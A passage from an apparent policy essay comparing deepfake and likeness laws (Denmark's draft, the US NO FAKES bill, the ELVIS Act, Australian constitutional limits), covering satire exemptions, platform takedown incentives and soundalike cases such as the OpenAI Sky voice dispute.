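Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure what they may publish. The Danish parliament's culture committee raised this with the minister and asked whether the government had documented any cases in which deepfakes had threatened Danish democracy. The objection is strong because good political parody is often untrue, damaging to a reputation and believable for the first few seconds. The ministry replied that satirists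 are safer when it is clearer that they are joking, a standard that protects broad comedy better than deadpan.

The Australian Constitution would also limit a new right over likeness. The High Court has held that it protects communication about government and politics, so a law restricting that communication must have a legitimate purpose and be proportionate. A ban on all unauthorised replicas of politicians would be open to challenge, but a narrower ban on passing off a fake speech as real during an election would be easier to defend.

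The Danish draft lets journalists reproduce an existing imitation when that is a natural and necessary part of covering current events. A broadcaster could show a fake clip of the Prime Minister in a story about how the clip spread, but couldn't use it to liven up an unrelated story. This is stricter than NO FAKES, which exempts genuine news reporting more generally.

America's NO FAKES bill allows replicas in documentaries and in historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. The Danish draft has no such exemption, so a film-maker would have to rely on a clear label. A caption should work for a documentary that recreates a lost speech, but it suits a drama less well, because few viewers would want one under the lead character for the whole film.

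### Wrongful removals

Platforms will decide most of these disputes before any judge does. They earn almost nothing from a single satirical clip and may face a penalty if they leave up an unlawful one, so their safest policy is to remove any clip that draws a complaint.

NO FAKES makes this incentive very strong. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to US$750,000 for each work, while someone who knowingly sends a false notice risks damages starting at US$25,000. A user who wants a clip restored may have to go to court within 14 days, which few amateur comedians would do. Under the bill, platforms would also be expected to use digital fingerprints to keep removed material from returning. Fingerprinting can detect another copy of a video, but not whether that copy is part of a news report about the original.

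Supporters can reply that slow removal also does harm, since a fake can reach a million people while its victim waits for a hearing. Platforms could take down sexual fakes immediately, as eSafety can already require, but give people who posted other material a short time to respond first, unless the fake threatened serious harm. European Union rules, on which Denmark relies, require platforms to give reasons for removing material and all but the smallest to provide a free way to complain. These protections don't help much if a platform removes a joke about that night's debate and restores it only a month later.

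### Lookalikes and soundalikes

Some people naturally look or sound like someone famous, and they own their faces and voices too. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said it had hired another actress, who was using her own natural voice. If that is right, a law based only on similarity could stop the actress from licensing her own voice.

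The ELVIS Act is open to this problem because it protects a voice against a "simulation" without requiring that a computer make it. The law could therefore cover a human impressionist, although it has exceptions for parody and other protected speech. The Danish draft and NO FAKES apply only to digital imitations, so neither would cover a live tribute act. But the Danish right doesn't depend on intent, and its test is whether people could confuse the imitation with a real person. A digital clone of someone who happens to sound like another person might therefore infringe that person's right, even if nobody meant to imitate them.

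Parliament could provide a defence for anyone who made a replica from a consenting person's own face or voice and did not present it as somebody else. Anyone relying on the defence would have to keep the recordings and the signed consent as proof. The defence should not apply if they chose a soundalike in order to trade on a famous person's voice. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won the right to sue Ford in California after its advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her.

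Courts would then need evidence of what the company intended, such as a casting brief that named the star or an earlier offer that she had refused. Johansson said OpenAI had twice asked her to provide the voice. That would have been useful evidence for her, but it would not have proved that the other actress was imitating her, because a company that fails to hire its first choice may innocently look for someone similar.
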